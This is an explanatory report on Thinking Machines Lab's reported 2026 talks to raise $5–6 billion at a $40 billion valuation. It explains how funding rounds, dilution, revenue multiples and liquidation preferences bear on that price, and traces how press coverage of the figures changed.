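# Thinking Machines Lab's 2026 funding talks at a $40 billion valuation

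## The company and how a private funding round works

Thinking Machines Lab is a San Francisco company that trains artificial intelligence models and sells customers tools for adapting models to their own purposes. In September 2026 it was in talks to sell new shares to investors at a price that would value the company at $40 billion or more before the new investment. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, the first report of the talks, put the amount at $1 billion or more and named Accel, a venture capital firm and existing shareholder, as the likely lead investor. The Information soon revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with about half coming from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026).

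### Founding and aim

Mira Murati, the company's founder and chief executive, was previously chief technology officer of OpenAI. Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* credits her with leading the development of ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and the code-writing system Codex over six years there. She was also interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, after the board ousted Sam Altman and before he returned. She left OpenAI in September 2024.

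By January 2025 Murati had recruited five co-founders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI: John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, and Zoph and Weng had been vice presidents of research there. Four of the five have since left Thinking Machines. When Murati announced the company in February 2025, it had about 30 researchers from leading AI labs, 20 of them from OpenAI, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*.

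Much less was known about what the company would sell than about who worked there. Thinking Machines Lab says on its website that it aims to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It argues that a few top labs hold most of the knowledge of how to train advanced AI, and that people outside those labs find the resulting systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values. A big lab's customers mostly get the same model as everyone else and steer it with written instructions. Thinking Machines wants customers to be able to change the model itself.

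The company has released two products so far. Tinker is a paid service for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data to adapt it to a task. Inkling is the company's own family of models, first released in July 2026 with open weights, which means the company published the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company said Inkling was not the strongest model available and presented it as a model customers could adapt, perhaps getting better results at lower cost.

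The company also commits on its website to building models "at the frontier of capabilities" in fields such as science and programming. That goal is slightly at odds with the modest pitch for Inkling, and it greatly increases the amount of money the company needs. Training new models that can compete with the best is among the most expensive things a young company can attempt, whereas a business that helps people adapt existing models is fairly cheap to start.

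### How a round sets a price

Thinking Machines is a private company, so its shares don't trade on a stock exchange and have no daily market price. The company and its investors agree on a price only occasionally, when it sells shares to raise money. Investors call each such sale a round.

Many of the buyers are venture capital firms, which mostly invest money supplied by limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments and rich families. The limited partners commit money to a fund for about ten years and let the firm choose the companies. They generally get it back, with any profit, when one of those companies lists on a stock exchange or a buyer acquires it. In the meantime, the firm tells them how its investments are doing. Amir Efrati, a reporter at The Information, said the published terms of the 2026 talks came from what Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor in Thinking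 Machines, had told its own investors.

A company usually begins a round by pitching to several investors at once. One of them becomes the lead investor, which examines the business and negotiates the price and terms. The two sides normally record these in a term sheet, a short document that is mostly not legally binding. Other investors then decide whether to join on those terms. The lead often, but not always, puts in the most money. In the 2026 talks, Accel would lead the round and Nvidia would supply about half the cash.

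Lawyers then draw up the full contracts, and at the closing the investors send the money and the company issues new shares to them. Until then either side can usually walk away or ask for different terms, so a company reported to be "in talks" may not raise the money. Thinking Machines sought a valuation of $50 billion or more in late 2025, but those talks ended without a deal.

The money in such a round goes to the company. Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but the total number of shares grows, so each of them owns a smaller fraction of the company, an effect called dilution.

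How much dilution there is depends on two numbers. The pre-money valuation is the value that the company and its investors agree on before the new investment is added. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new money. The new investors' fraction of the company is the amount they invest divided by the post-money valuation:

new investors' share = investment ÷ (pre-money valuation + investment)

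### The July 2025 seed round

In July 2025 Thinking Machines announced that it had raised $2 billion in its first big round, at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion. The post-money valuation was therefore $12 billion, and the new investors together received 2/12 of the company, or 16.7%.

Suppose the company had 100 million shares before the round. At a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, each share is worth $100, so a $2 billion investment buys 20 million new shares and brings the total to 120 million. An early employee with 1 million shares owned 1% of the company before the round and owns 0.83% after it. Those shares are still worth $100 million because the company now has an extra $2 billion in cash. Dilution makes existing holders poorer only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth, and nobody can be sure what shares in such a young company are worth.

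Press accounts give two valuations for the seed round, one before the investment (pre-money) and one after it (post-money). Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the pre-money figure. Malik's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's AI Startup Raises $2B Seed Funding Round* cites Reuters for the post-money figure of $12 billion. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* describes the price proposed in the 2026 talks as a fourfold increase, comparing the $40 billion pre-money figure with the earlier $10 billion. The Next Web starts from $12 billion and calculates an increase of a little more than threefold. The second comparison is the better guide for someone who bought shares in the seed round, since $12 billion was the value of all the shares, including the new ones, once the round had closed. Even this probably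 overstates that investor's gain, because Nvidia put more money into the company in March 2026, and any shares issued since the seed round account for part of the $40 billion.

Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the venture firms Accel and Conviction Partners took part. Other investors, according to Malik, included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the network equipment maker Cisco, the business software company ServiceNow and the trading firm Jane Street. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* adds the government of Albania, where Murati was born. Nvidia, AMD and Cisco make equipment for AI data centers, so the company's growth could bring them sales as well as investment returns.

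News of the round leaked months before it closed, much as happened in 2026. In April 2025, Reuters' *A16z eyes leading mega round in former OpenAI CTO's startup Thinking Machines* cited four sources for talks at a $10 billion valuation, with Andreessen Horowitz (A16z) as the lead investor. Murati had just doubled her fundraising target to $2 billion, according to a Business Insider report discussed in Fortune's *The oxymoron of Mira Murati's reported $2 billion seed round* (2025). The leaked valuation and lead investor both turned out to be right. But the company's attempt to raise money in late 2025 failed, so its record gives little reason either to treat leaked talks as a completed deal or to dismiss them as gossip.

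A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. The names describe the order of the rounds, but people had come to expect a seed round to be small, which is why Fortune's title uses the word "oxymoron". *Mira Murati's reported $2 billion 'seed' funding* (Garfinkle, 2025) gives earlier records from the data firm PitchBook. The largest seed deal of 2015 was $50 million, for the business behind the women's health drug Addyi, and the largest to close in the first months of 2025 was $200 million, for Lila Sciences. The nearest precedent was Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had raised $1 billion in what Garfinkle also counts as a seed round. The Thinking Machines round was twice that size and forty times the 2015 record.

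Very large early rounds have since become much more common. In January, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Now, 40% of seed and Series A rounds are clearing that bar* that, according to the data firm Crunchbase, over 40% of the money in seed and Series A rounds so far that year had gone into rounds of $100 million or more. This figure covers less than a month and is a share of the money, although the title suggests a share of the rounds. In December 2026, the computer scientist Jeff Dean announced a $1.2 billion seed round for a new company, Discovery Loop, still well short of what Thinking Machines had raised.

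### Why AI developers need so much money so early

Most software companies can sell an early version of their product and use the revenue to fund part of their growth, but a company that trains large AI models has to do most of its spending first. Training takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and many experiments fail before one leads to a model that anybody would pay for. Researchers who know how to do this work can also ask for very high pay because every large lab wants them. Thinking Machines sought up to $5 billion in late 2025 for research, hiring and computing, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, gives similar reasons for Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion round: to assemble a team and move quickly, with enough computing to run experiments on the scale of much larger organizations.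 Discovery Loop had 43 people, so it had raised about $28 million per person, far more than it could need for salaries in the near future. Thinking Machines has planned for even more computing. In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next generation of AI systems, starting in early 2027; a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Its competitors are raising far more than a $2 billion seed round. In February 2026 alone, OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $30 billion, according to Lazarus (2026), *February was the biggest month in venture history*.

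### Comparing the price with revenue

Investors often compare the price of a young company with its sales. Because those sales can change quickly, they tend to use annualized revenue, or run rate, which takes recent revenue, usually one month's, and scales it up to a full year. A company that took in $20 million last month has annualized revenue of $240 million, even if it has never taken in that much in a year. The figure can mislead if the month was unusual. It is fairly reliable for a business with yearly subscriptions, but less so for one that charges by use, where a few customers might run a large job in March and nothing in April. It also leaves out costs, so a company can have a high run rate and lose money on every sale.

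The revenue multiple is the company's valuation divided by its annualized revenue. A recent example is Modal, a company that rents out computing for AI, whose funding round Accel also led. Stanciuc (2026) reported the round in October 2026 in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*. Modal's valuation of $15.75 billion, divided by annualized revenue of a little over $1 billion, gives a multiple of a little under 16. A high multiple normally means that investors expect revenue to grow a great deal, because current revenue would take far too long to justify the price they paid.

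Reuters noted in April 2025 that Thinking Machines had no revenue and no products, so its seed valuation could not be expressed as a multiple of revenue. The investors who agreed to a $10 billion valuation were paying for Murati, the people she had hired and what they might build. By September 2026 the company had annualized revenue of a few hundred million dollars or more, according to PYMNTS, which was relaying The Information's report. If that revenue was below $1 billion, the proposed $40 billion valuation would be more than 40 times revenue.

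## What was reported and how the figures changed

### The first report and its correction

Nearly every figure for the 2026 talks comes from one article, which The Information published on September 3, 2026, and changed within hours. The article's summary cites one unnamed "person with knowledge of the fundraise" for a raise of at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The $1 billion minimum is not very informative, since it fits a raise of $1.2 billion as well as one of $10 billion.

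According to the summary, Accel was in talks to lead the round. PYMNTS, which described the article in more detail the next day, used weaker words, saying Accel was considering leading the round and Nvidia had discussed taking part. By either account, no investor had committed any money.

The technology news site TechCrunch repeated the terms on the afternoon of September 3 and added that, according to a source with knowledge of the company's finances, annualized revenue was above $100 million. That gave the story a second unnamed source, but only for the revenue. The amount being raised and the valuation still depended on The Information's reporting.

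The Information then revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, which put Nvidia's half at roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The minimum valuation stayed at $40 billion. The Next Web places the revision on September 3, after TechCrunch's story. Because the reported amount rose fivefold in an afternoon, The Information had probably learned more about a round that was this large all along.

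According to The Next Web, the revised version "names Nvidia", which suggests that the first version did not. But the PYMNTS article includes both the old amount and Nvidia's interest. The Information may have revised its story in stages, or it may have mentioned Nvidia from the start as a possible participant. In either case, Nvidia's reported role changed from possible participant to probable largest investor.

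The correction also changes how much of the company investors would get. At a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, $1 billion would buy 1/41 of the company, or 2.4%, while $5 billion would buy 5/45, or 11.1%, and $6 billion would buy 6/46, or 13.0%. Existing shareholders' stakes would shrink by the same percentages.

*Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation* (Park, 2026) describes Nvidia as "separately in discussions" to invest about $2.5 billion, and says it is unclear whether this is part of the $5 billion to $6 billion or additional. If it is additional, the total would be $7.5 billion to $8.5 billion. The article is weak evidence for a larger round, because its publisher, Forkast, calls Park a "Forkast mind", which seems to mean an AI persona, and the article dates Tinker's launch to July 2026, although The Decoder had reported it the previous October. Since $2.5 billion is exactly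 half of $5 billion, Park and The Next Web are probably describing the same money.

### Why many outlets kept the $1 billion figure

Most news sites that covered the talks rewrote The Information's scoop, and many never reported the revised figure. The Next Web wrote that the story changed faster than the sites copying it could keep up, and that "nobody was careless". That is fair to TechCrunch and RuntimeWire, which published on September 3, but a bit generous to the sites that published the old figure on September 4, including PYMNTS, Tech Funding News and The American Bazaar.

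The Information's paywall probably contributed. The free summary has the $1 billion figure, even though the headline above it has "Billions", so a writer without a subscription who went back to check could easily have come away with the old number. And when a publisher revises an article at the same web address, nothing prompts writers who have already based stories on it to look again.

The first figure, "at least $1 billion", is still true of a $5 billion round, but some outlets also dropped "at least", which made it wrong. The PYMNTS article has "at least $1 billion" in its text but "$1 Billion" in its headline. *Accel in talks to lead $1 billion funding round for Thinking Machines* (Sunil, 2026), in The American Bazaar, keeps "at least" for the valuation but drops it for the size of the round.

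Later analyses still used the old figure. RuntimeWire argued that $1 billion would not pay for the gigawatt of computing that Thinking Machines had agreed to deploy with Nvidia. The Next Web agrees, but by then the company was reportedly seeking five or six times as much. Tech Funding News based an entire analysis on the smaller amount the day after The Information had replaced it.

By September 6 at least seven other outlets had written about the talks, but none appears to have had its own source for the amount or the valuation, so their agreement is not further evidence for either figure.

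### Where the information came from

Efrati, The Information's reporter, traced the terms to Andreessen Horowitz in a post on X. The Next Web described this as a shareholder briefing its limited partners, which is different from a company announcing a round. The unnamed person in the original article could have been one of those limited partners, an employee of the firm or someone else who had seen what the firm sent out.

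Andreessen Horowitz led the seed round, so it was in a good position to know the terms. A lead investor normally negotiates the right to see regular financial reports and to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep its percentage of the company. A company offering those shares has to tell the investor the size of the round and the share price. If Andreessen Horowitz has these rights, it probably got the figures from the company itself.

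It would have known less about whether the deal would happen, because that depended on decisions inside Accel and Nvidia. The limited partners would have known even less, because they hear only what the firm chooses to tell them. The talks can also change between the briefing and a reporter hearing about it.

Existing shareholders also gain from a higher price. When a venture firm reports to its limited partners, it usually values a private company at the price in the latest round. The seed investors together paid $2 billion for one sixth of Thinking Machines, a stake that would be worth about $6.7 billion at a $40 billion valuation. Their unrealized gain would be up to $4.7 billion, though probably somewhat less because Nvidia's investment in March 2026 will have diluted them. A venture firm can cite such a gain when it raises its next fund from limited partners.

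A higher valuation also means less dilution. Raising $5 billion would give new investors 11.1% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, compared with 20% at $20 billion.

Publicity can also help a deal. Once a price has been reported, other investors tend to treat it as the starting point and may worry about missing out. This would have helped a company whose previous fundraising attempt had failed.

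Accel's interests are more mixed than Andreessen Horowitz's. A high price raises the value of the shares Accel already owns but makes the new ones more expensive. If Accel agrees to lead the round at a $40 billion valuation, that will be better evidence of what Thinking Machines is worth than anything a shareholder who isn't buying has told its own investors.

There are also reasons to believe the figures. US law forbids investment firms from misleading the investors in their funds, who would eventually see the final price anyway. The valuation also wasn't especially flattering. Efrati called it lower than the company had wanted, though still high for such a young lab. The leak is therefore fairly good evidence of the terms under discussion in early September, but much weaker evidence that anyone would sign a deal.

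### The November reports

On November 5, 2026, Business Insider reported that Thinking Machines was raising $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, in a round led by Accel. The Information had earlier reported a raise of $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, so both new figures were at the bottom of the earlier ranges. On these terms, the post-money valuation would be $45 billion.

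The new report makes it more likely that the talks were still going on after two months and that the valuation had not changed. How much more likely depends on Business Insider's source. Someone inside Accel or Thinking Machines would provide real corroboration, but someone who had heard the same briefing from Andreessen Horowitz would add little.

Some sites that repeated the story presented it as a company announcement. The Chinese technology news site DoNews headlined its article *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, roughly "Thinking Machines Lab raises $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation", which sounds like a finished deal. But in the text below the headline, the company "announced the start" of a round with a $5 billion target. According to a disclaimer at the bottom, an AI model generated the text automatically.

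No known company statement supports the word "announced". DoNews also reports that Thinking Machines released a new model, Inkling 2 Small, on the same day. The software may have merged the company's news of the release with the press report about its funding.

The Russian business site RB.RU was more careful in its headline. Nikita Statsenko's article, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, is headlined with the startup "preparing to raise" $5 billion at a valuation that "may reach" $40 billion. But the subheading presents that valuation as settled, with the company's value more than tripling in a year.

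The main reports and some of the articles that relayed them compare as follows.

| Date (2026) | Outlet or author | Amount | Pre-money valuation | Investors named | Source of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | The Information, first version | At least $1 billion | At least $40 billion | Accel as possible lead | One unnamed person |
| September 3, later | The Information, revised version | $5 billion to $6 billion | At least $40 billion | Accel as possible lead, Nvidia for about half | Andreessen Horowitz's briefing to its limited partners, according to Efrati |
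| September 4 | PYMNTS | At least $1 billion | At least $40 billion | Accel, Nvidia | The Information |
| September 4 | Sunil | $1 billion | At least $40 billion | Accel | The Information |
| September 5 | Park | $5 billion to $6 billion, perhaps plus $2.5 billion from Nvidia | At least $40 billion | Accel, Nvidia | Other press reports |
| November 5 | Business Insider | $5 billion | $40 billion | Accel as lead | Press report without company confirmation |
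| November 6 | DoNews | $5 billion | $40 billion | None | AI-generated text that credits the company |

### What the company has confirmed

The two investments that Thinking Machines has publicly confirmed both came before these talks. The first was the seed round. DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* reports that the company itself disclosed the amount, valuation and main investors in July 2025.

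The second is Nvidia's March 2026 investment. When Thinking Machines Lab announced the companies' computing partnership, it called this "a significant investment" and gave no amount or valuation. The money is separate from the $2.5 billion to $3 billion that Nvidia was reportedly considering in September.

The proposed round's size, the $40 billion valuation, Accel's role and Nvidia's half all come from press reports that the company has not confirmed. Park wrote on September 5 that neither Accel nor Thinking Machines had commented.

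This silence doesn't help much in telling whether the deal was slowly closing or had stalled, because the company was just as quiet before it confirmed its seed round. Reuters reported those talks in April 2025. On June 23 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had raised the money, and a company spokesperson declined to comment. The company confirmed the round about three weeks later, roughly three months after the Reuters report. By December 5, 2026, roughly three months had also passed since The Information's first article.

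As of December 5, 2026, the round was still unconfirmed. No outlet appears to have reported that it had closed, collapsed or changed terms since Business Insider's report. The research firm Sacra's company profile, which was updated after that report, still lists $2 billion in total funding and a $12 billion valuation. The profile would probably have included a $5 billion round if one had been publicly announced, but it is unreliable on undisclosed funding. Its total is no higher than the seed round alone, so it omits whatever Nvidia invested in March.

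## What a $40 billion price means

With the pre-money valuation fixed at $40 billion, the amount raised changes how much of the company the new investors own but not the price of a share. In the seed-round example, the company had 120 million shares after the round closed. If it has issued no more since, each share costs about $333, whether investors buy $1 billion worth or $6 billion.

| Amount raised | Post-money valuation | New shares | New investors' stake | Seed investors' stake afterwards |
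|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $41 billion | 3 million | 2.4% | 16.3% |
| $5 billion | $45 billion | 15 million | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| $6 billion | $46 billion | 18 million | 13.0% | 14.5% |

If Nvidia supplied half of a $5 billion raise, it would get 5.6% of the company on top of the shares it already has. The early employee with 1 million shares, who owned 0.83% after the seed round, would own 0.74%, worth $333 million on paper.

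### Threefold or fourfold

A share that seed investors bought for $100 would be worth $333, or 3.3 times as much. The Next Web calculated the same multiple. PYMNTS reported a fourfold rise, which counts the seed investors' own $2 billion as growth.

Nvidia's investment in March 2026 complicates this a little, because Thinking Machines Lab didn't disclose a price. If Nvidia bought shares, the two companies must have agreed on a price, quite possibly at a valuation between $12 billion and $40 billion. Suppose Nvidia invested $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $20 billion. It would have bought 6 million shares at $167 each. The $40 billion would then cover 126 million shares at $317 each, which is 3.2 times the seed price but only 1.9 times what Nvidia paid. Nvidia could also have used a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares at a price linked to a later round, in which case the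 March deal may not have set a price.

### The attempt at $50 billion or more

By mid-November 2025, nine months after Murati announced the company, it was already seeking a higher valuation than the $40 billion now under discussion. *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (Babu, 2025) relayed a Bloomberg report of early talks at about $50 billion. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought the figure could reach $55 billion or $60 billion. The Decoder reported that the company was seeking up to $5 billion, the same amount Business Insider reported a year later.

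The company had little to show investors at that point. Its only product, Tinker, had launched the month before and did not become generally available until December. In January 2026, while the company was still seeking a $50 billion valuation, several employees left within days, including two co-founders. The departures "rattled" some existing investors, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, which cites The Information. The talks produced no deal, which The Next Web attributes partly to the departures. The price may well have been another reason, since the company had barely begun to sell anything.

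The Next Web calculates that the new price is at least 20% below what the company wanted in 2025. That is right if the $50 billion was a pre-money figure, but neither Babu nor The Decoder specifies this. If the $50 billion included $5 billion of new money, the pre-money valuation was $45 billion and the reduction is 11%. Compared with the $60 billion that some sources mentioned, the reduction is a third if that figure was pre-money.

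The $40 billion price is lower than the $50 billion or more that the company sought earlier, which no investor paid. A round at $40 billion would not be a "down round", in which a company sells shares for less than it did in the previous round, because the last publicly known price is the lower seed price. The Next Web goes slightly too far when it describes $40 billion as a price that Accel's peers "walked away from ten months ago". They turned down the higher price, and some of them might have accepted $40 billion.

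The lower price does dilute existing shareholders more. To raise $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, the company would have had to sell 9.1% of itself, compared with 11.1% at $40 billion. The drop also looks bigger given what has happened since November 2025. The company has released its own models and gone from almost no sales to annualized revenue that is probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars. By autumn 2026, investors were also paying much more for some other AI companies. These changes would normally raise a company's price, so the 2025 target was probably too high, and investors have probably also marked the company down for losing so many of its founders.

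### The price compared with revenue

A $40 billion valuation is 400 times annualized revenue if that revenue is $100 million, 133 times if it is $300 million, and 80 times if it is $500 million. The Next Web also gives a range of 80 to 400. The revenue figures come from unnamed people and are unaudited. The top of the range is probably too high, because $300 million fits both TechCrunch's report and The Information's, but $100 million fits neither. The multiple could also be below 80, since "hundreds of millions" could mean $900 million, which would give a multiple of 44.

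Other AI companies help show how unusual these multiples are. Modal, the computing company whose October round Accel led, has a multiple of a little under 16. Applied Compute, a startup that trains custom AI systems for businesses, is closer to Tinker's market. Investors have reportedly valued it at $3.25 billion on annualized revenue of $100 million. Cognition makes Devin, an AI agent that writes software. In September it raised more than $2 billion at a $48 billion valuation, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and Accel, according to *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Its annualized revenue was almost $900 million.

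Anthropic is much larger. It went public on November 19, 2026, and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Four quarters at that level would total $68 billion.

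The table shows each company's reported valuation divided by its annualized revenue. The last column shows how much annualized revenue Thinking Machines would need to have the same multiple at a $40 billion valuation.

| Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Revenue multiple | Revenue Thinking Machines would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | $40 billion | $300 million (assumed) | 133 | – |
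| Cognition, September | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | About 53 | $750 million |
| Applied Compute | $3.25 billion | $100 million | 32.5 | $1.2 billion |
| Anthropic, first day of trading | $1.75 trillion | $68 billion | About 26 | $1.6 billion |
| Modal, October | $15.75 billion | A little over $1 billion | A little under 16 | $2.5 billion |

This basis slightly favors Thinking Machines, because Anthropic's market value includes the cash it raised in the listing. Counting a $5 billion raise in the same way would value Thinking Machines at $45 billion and make its multiple 150. Stanciuc doesn't specify whether Modal's valuation is pre-money or post-money, but the difference is small because the new money was less than 5% of the total. Anthropic's multiple also depends on the date. By December 4 its shares had risen to about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's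 revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), which would put the multiple at about 32.

None of these adjustments closes the gap. If Thinking Machines has annualized revenue of $300 million, its revenue is three times Applied Compute's and its valuation is twelve times as high. At the same valuation, it would need four times that revenue to match Applied Compute's multiple and more than eight times to match Modal's.

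### Why investors might pay more

At Applied Compute's multiple, a business with $300 million of annualized revenue would be worth a little under $10 billion. The other $30 billion or so would be for things that have not yet produced much revenue, such as the research team and the models it might build. The seed investors valued the company at $10 billion when it had no revenue, so by this estimate the price of its prospects has roughly tripled.

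Investors usually pay a high price relative to revenue because they expect growth, and Cognition shows how quickly growth can make such a price look reasonable. Its annualized revenue rose from $492 million in May to almost $900 million in September. Its valuation doubled in the 15 weeks before the September round, which implies that it was worth about $24 billion in May. That was about 49 times its revenue, compared with 53 times in September, so nearly all of the increase in valuation came from revenue growth. By late October investors were offering to value Cognition at $70 billion to $80 billion, or 78 to 89 times its September revenue. At the most optimistic estimate of Thinking Machines' revenue, its $40 billion valuation would be no higher relative to revenue.

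Investors can also justify a high price with a small chance of an enormous success. After a $5 billion raise, Thinking Machines would be worth about 2.6% of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading. If it had a 2.6% chance of becoming that valuable and would otherwise be worthless, investors would break even on average. In practice they would need much better odds, because the company would probably have to sell many more shares and investors expect a profit for taking the risk and waiting for years. If later rounds halved their stake and they wanted to triple their money on average, the chance of success would have to be about 15%. That seems very high for a company that has not claimed to have the strongest model.

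A more modest success would still require a lot of growth. To triple investors' money in five years from a post-money valuation of $45 billion, the company would have to be worth $135 billion, even if it never issued another share. At Anthropic's first-day multiple, that would take annualized revenue of about $5.3 billion, which means growing 77% a year from $300 million. At Modal's multiple, it would take about $8.6 billion, and revenue would have to almost double every year. Some AI companies have grown much faster than this. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic is one of the most successful companies in the industry, and most of its competitors have not grown that fast.

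Modal's chief executive said the business had grown more than fifteenfold in a year, yet investors paid only about 16 times revenue, which suggests that growth alone doesn't explain Thinking Machines' price. Modal's multiple is probably lower because it rents out computing power, some of which it has to buy from more than 20 cloud providers, so it probably makes much less profit per dollar of revenue than an ordinary software company. Tinker also depends on expensive hardware, and if its profit margins are like Modal's, investors should value its revenue more like Modal's. Modal also plans to launch more products for training and fine-tuning models, which would compete more closely with Tinker. Accel led Modal's round and would lead this one, so it is unusually well placed to compare the two companies.

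Current sales therefore support perhaps a quarter of the price, and less if Modal is the better comparison. An investor paying the full price has to believe that Tinker will grow very fast for years or that the company will become a major developer of its own models.

### Why the shares may be worth less than the headline price

A $45 billion post-money valuation doesn't necessarily mean the company's shares are worth $45 billion in total. The figure is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, which works if every share is the same. But in venture-backed companies, founders and employees usually hold common shares, while investors get preferred shares, which come with extra rights. The most common is a liquidation preference, which entitles investors to get their money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold.

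An investor with an ordinary liquidation preference can choose between two payments when the company is sold:

payment = the larger of (stake × sale price) and (original investment)

If the sale price is less than the original investment, the investor can at most take all of it.

Suppose the new investors put in $5 billion for 15 million of the company's 135 million shares, and a buyer later pays $90 billion for the company. The new investors do best by converting their preferred shares into common shares, and every shareholder gets $667 a share. If the buyer pays only $20 billion, the new investors do better by using their right to take their $5 billion back first. They get $333 a share, which leaves $15 billion for the other 120 million shares, or $125 each. Without that right, every shareholder would have received $148 a share. The new shares are worth more than the others because they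 bring in more in a low-priced sale and no less in a high-priced one. The headline valuation nevertheless applies their price to every share, as if all the shares had the same protection.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, estimated how much difference this makes for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the rights of each class of shares from the companies' certificates of incorporation, the legal charters that companies file with a state. Using a method similar to the one traders use to price options, they modeled each company's future value as a random path with very large swings and calculated what each class of shares would receive across all the possible sale prices and dates. They then found the total company value at which the newest shares would be worth exactly what investors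 had paid for them.

On average, the reported valuations were 48% above this fair value, and 14 companies had valuations more than twice their fair value. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Many of the newest investors negotiated more than a basic liquidation preference. In 30% of companies they ranked ahead of all other investors, in 24% they could block a stock market listing at a low price, and in 15% they had a guaranteed return if the company listed.

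The payments company Square, for example, gave such a guarantee when it sold new shares in October 2014. The buyers paid $15.46 a share, which gave Square a post-money valuation of $6 billion. Square guaranteed them at least $18.56 a share if it listed. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the whole company was worth $2.2 billion. Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, and the 2014 buyers received extra shares worth $93 million to make up the difference.

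The 2017 version of the study also has a simplified example that resembles the proposed Thinking Machines deal. A company sells 10% of itself at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, after earlier raising an amount equal to 5% of that valuation. Thinking Machines would be selling 11.1%, and its seed round raised 4.4% of $45 billion, not counting whatever Nvidia invested in March. If the new investors have only standard protections, the example company has a fair value of $771 million. On the same terms, Thinking Machines would be worth about $35 billion after the new money arrived, and an employee's common share would be worth about $260, not $333. If the new investors were also guaranteed their money back in a listing, Thinking Machines would be worth about $29 billion. If they instead had the right to twice their money back in a sale, it would be worth about $23 billion.

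These figures are rough because no report has described the rights that Accel and Nvidia would get, and the results depend on assumptions about how much the company's value will swing and how it will eventually be sold or listed. When Gornall and Strebulaev changed these assumptions, the overvaluation of the median company in their sample, originally 37%, ranged from 23% to 48%. The companies they studied also raised money in a different period, and investors competing for a popular AI company may have to accept weaker protections. Uber gave its latest investors few extra rights, and its valuation was only 12% too high.

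In the study, "overvalued" has a narrow meaning. The model assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares, and it measures only how much less the other shares are worth. If Accel and Nvidia were overpaying because they expected too much growth, the fair values above would also be too high.

Some evidence suggests that a company in Thinking Machines' position might offer investors generous terms. Of the companies in the 2017 sample, 44 had since been sold, listed or closed. The fifth of these with the worst results for investors had been overvalued by 79% on average, compared with 43% for the fifth with the best. Gornall and Strebulaev suspect that struggling companies offer new investors better protection to attract them. The evidence is weak because it covers only 44 companies, and Thinking Machines' revenue is growing. But the company has already failed to get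 a $50 billion valuation, and it may prefer to give up some rights rather than accept a lower headline valuation.

### Falling AI shares

The market for AI companies weakened during the talks. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy stock index, fell 5.5% on November 5, the day Business Insider reported the $5 billion raise. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether politics would slow data center construction. Chip stocks did worse, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). The Nasdaq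 fell again on December 4.

Private investors care about this because when listed AI companies are worth less, a later listing or sale of Thinking Machines is likely to bring in less. If its pre-money valuation fell by 12%, in line with the Nasdaq, to about $35 billion, a $5 billion investment would buy 12.5% of the company. If the valuation fell by a quarter, in line with chip shares, to $30 billion, the same investment would buy 14.3%.

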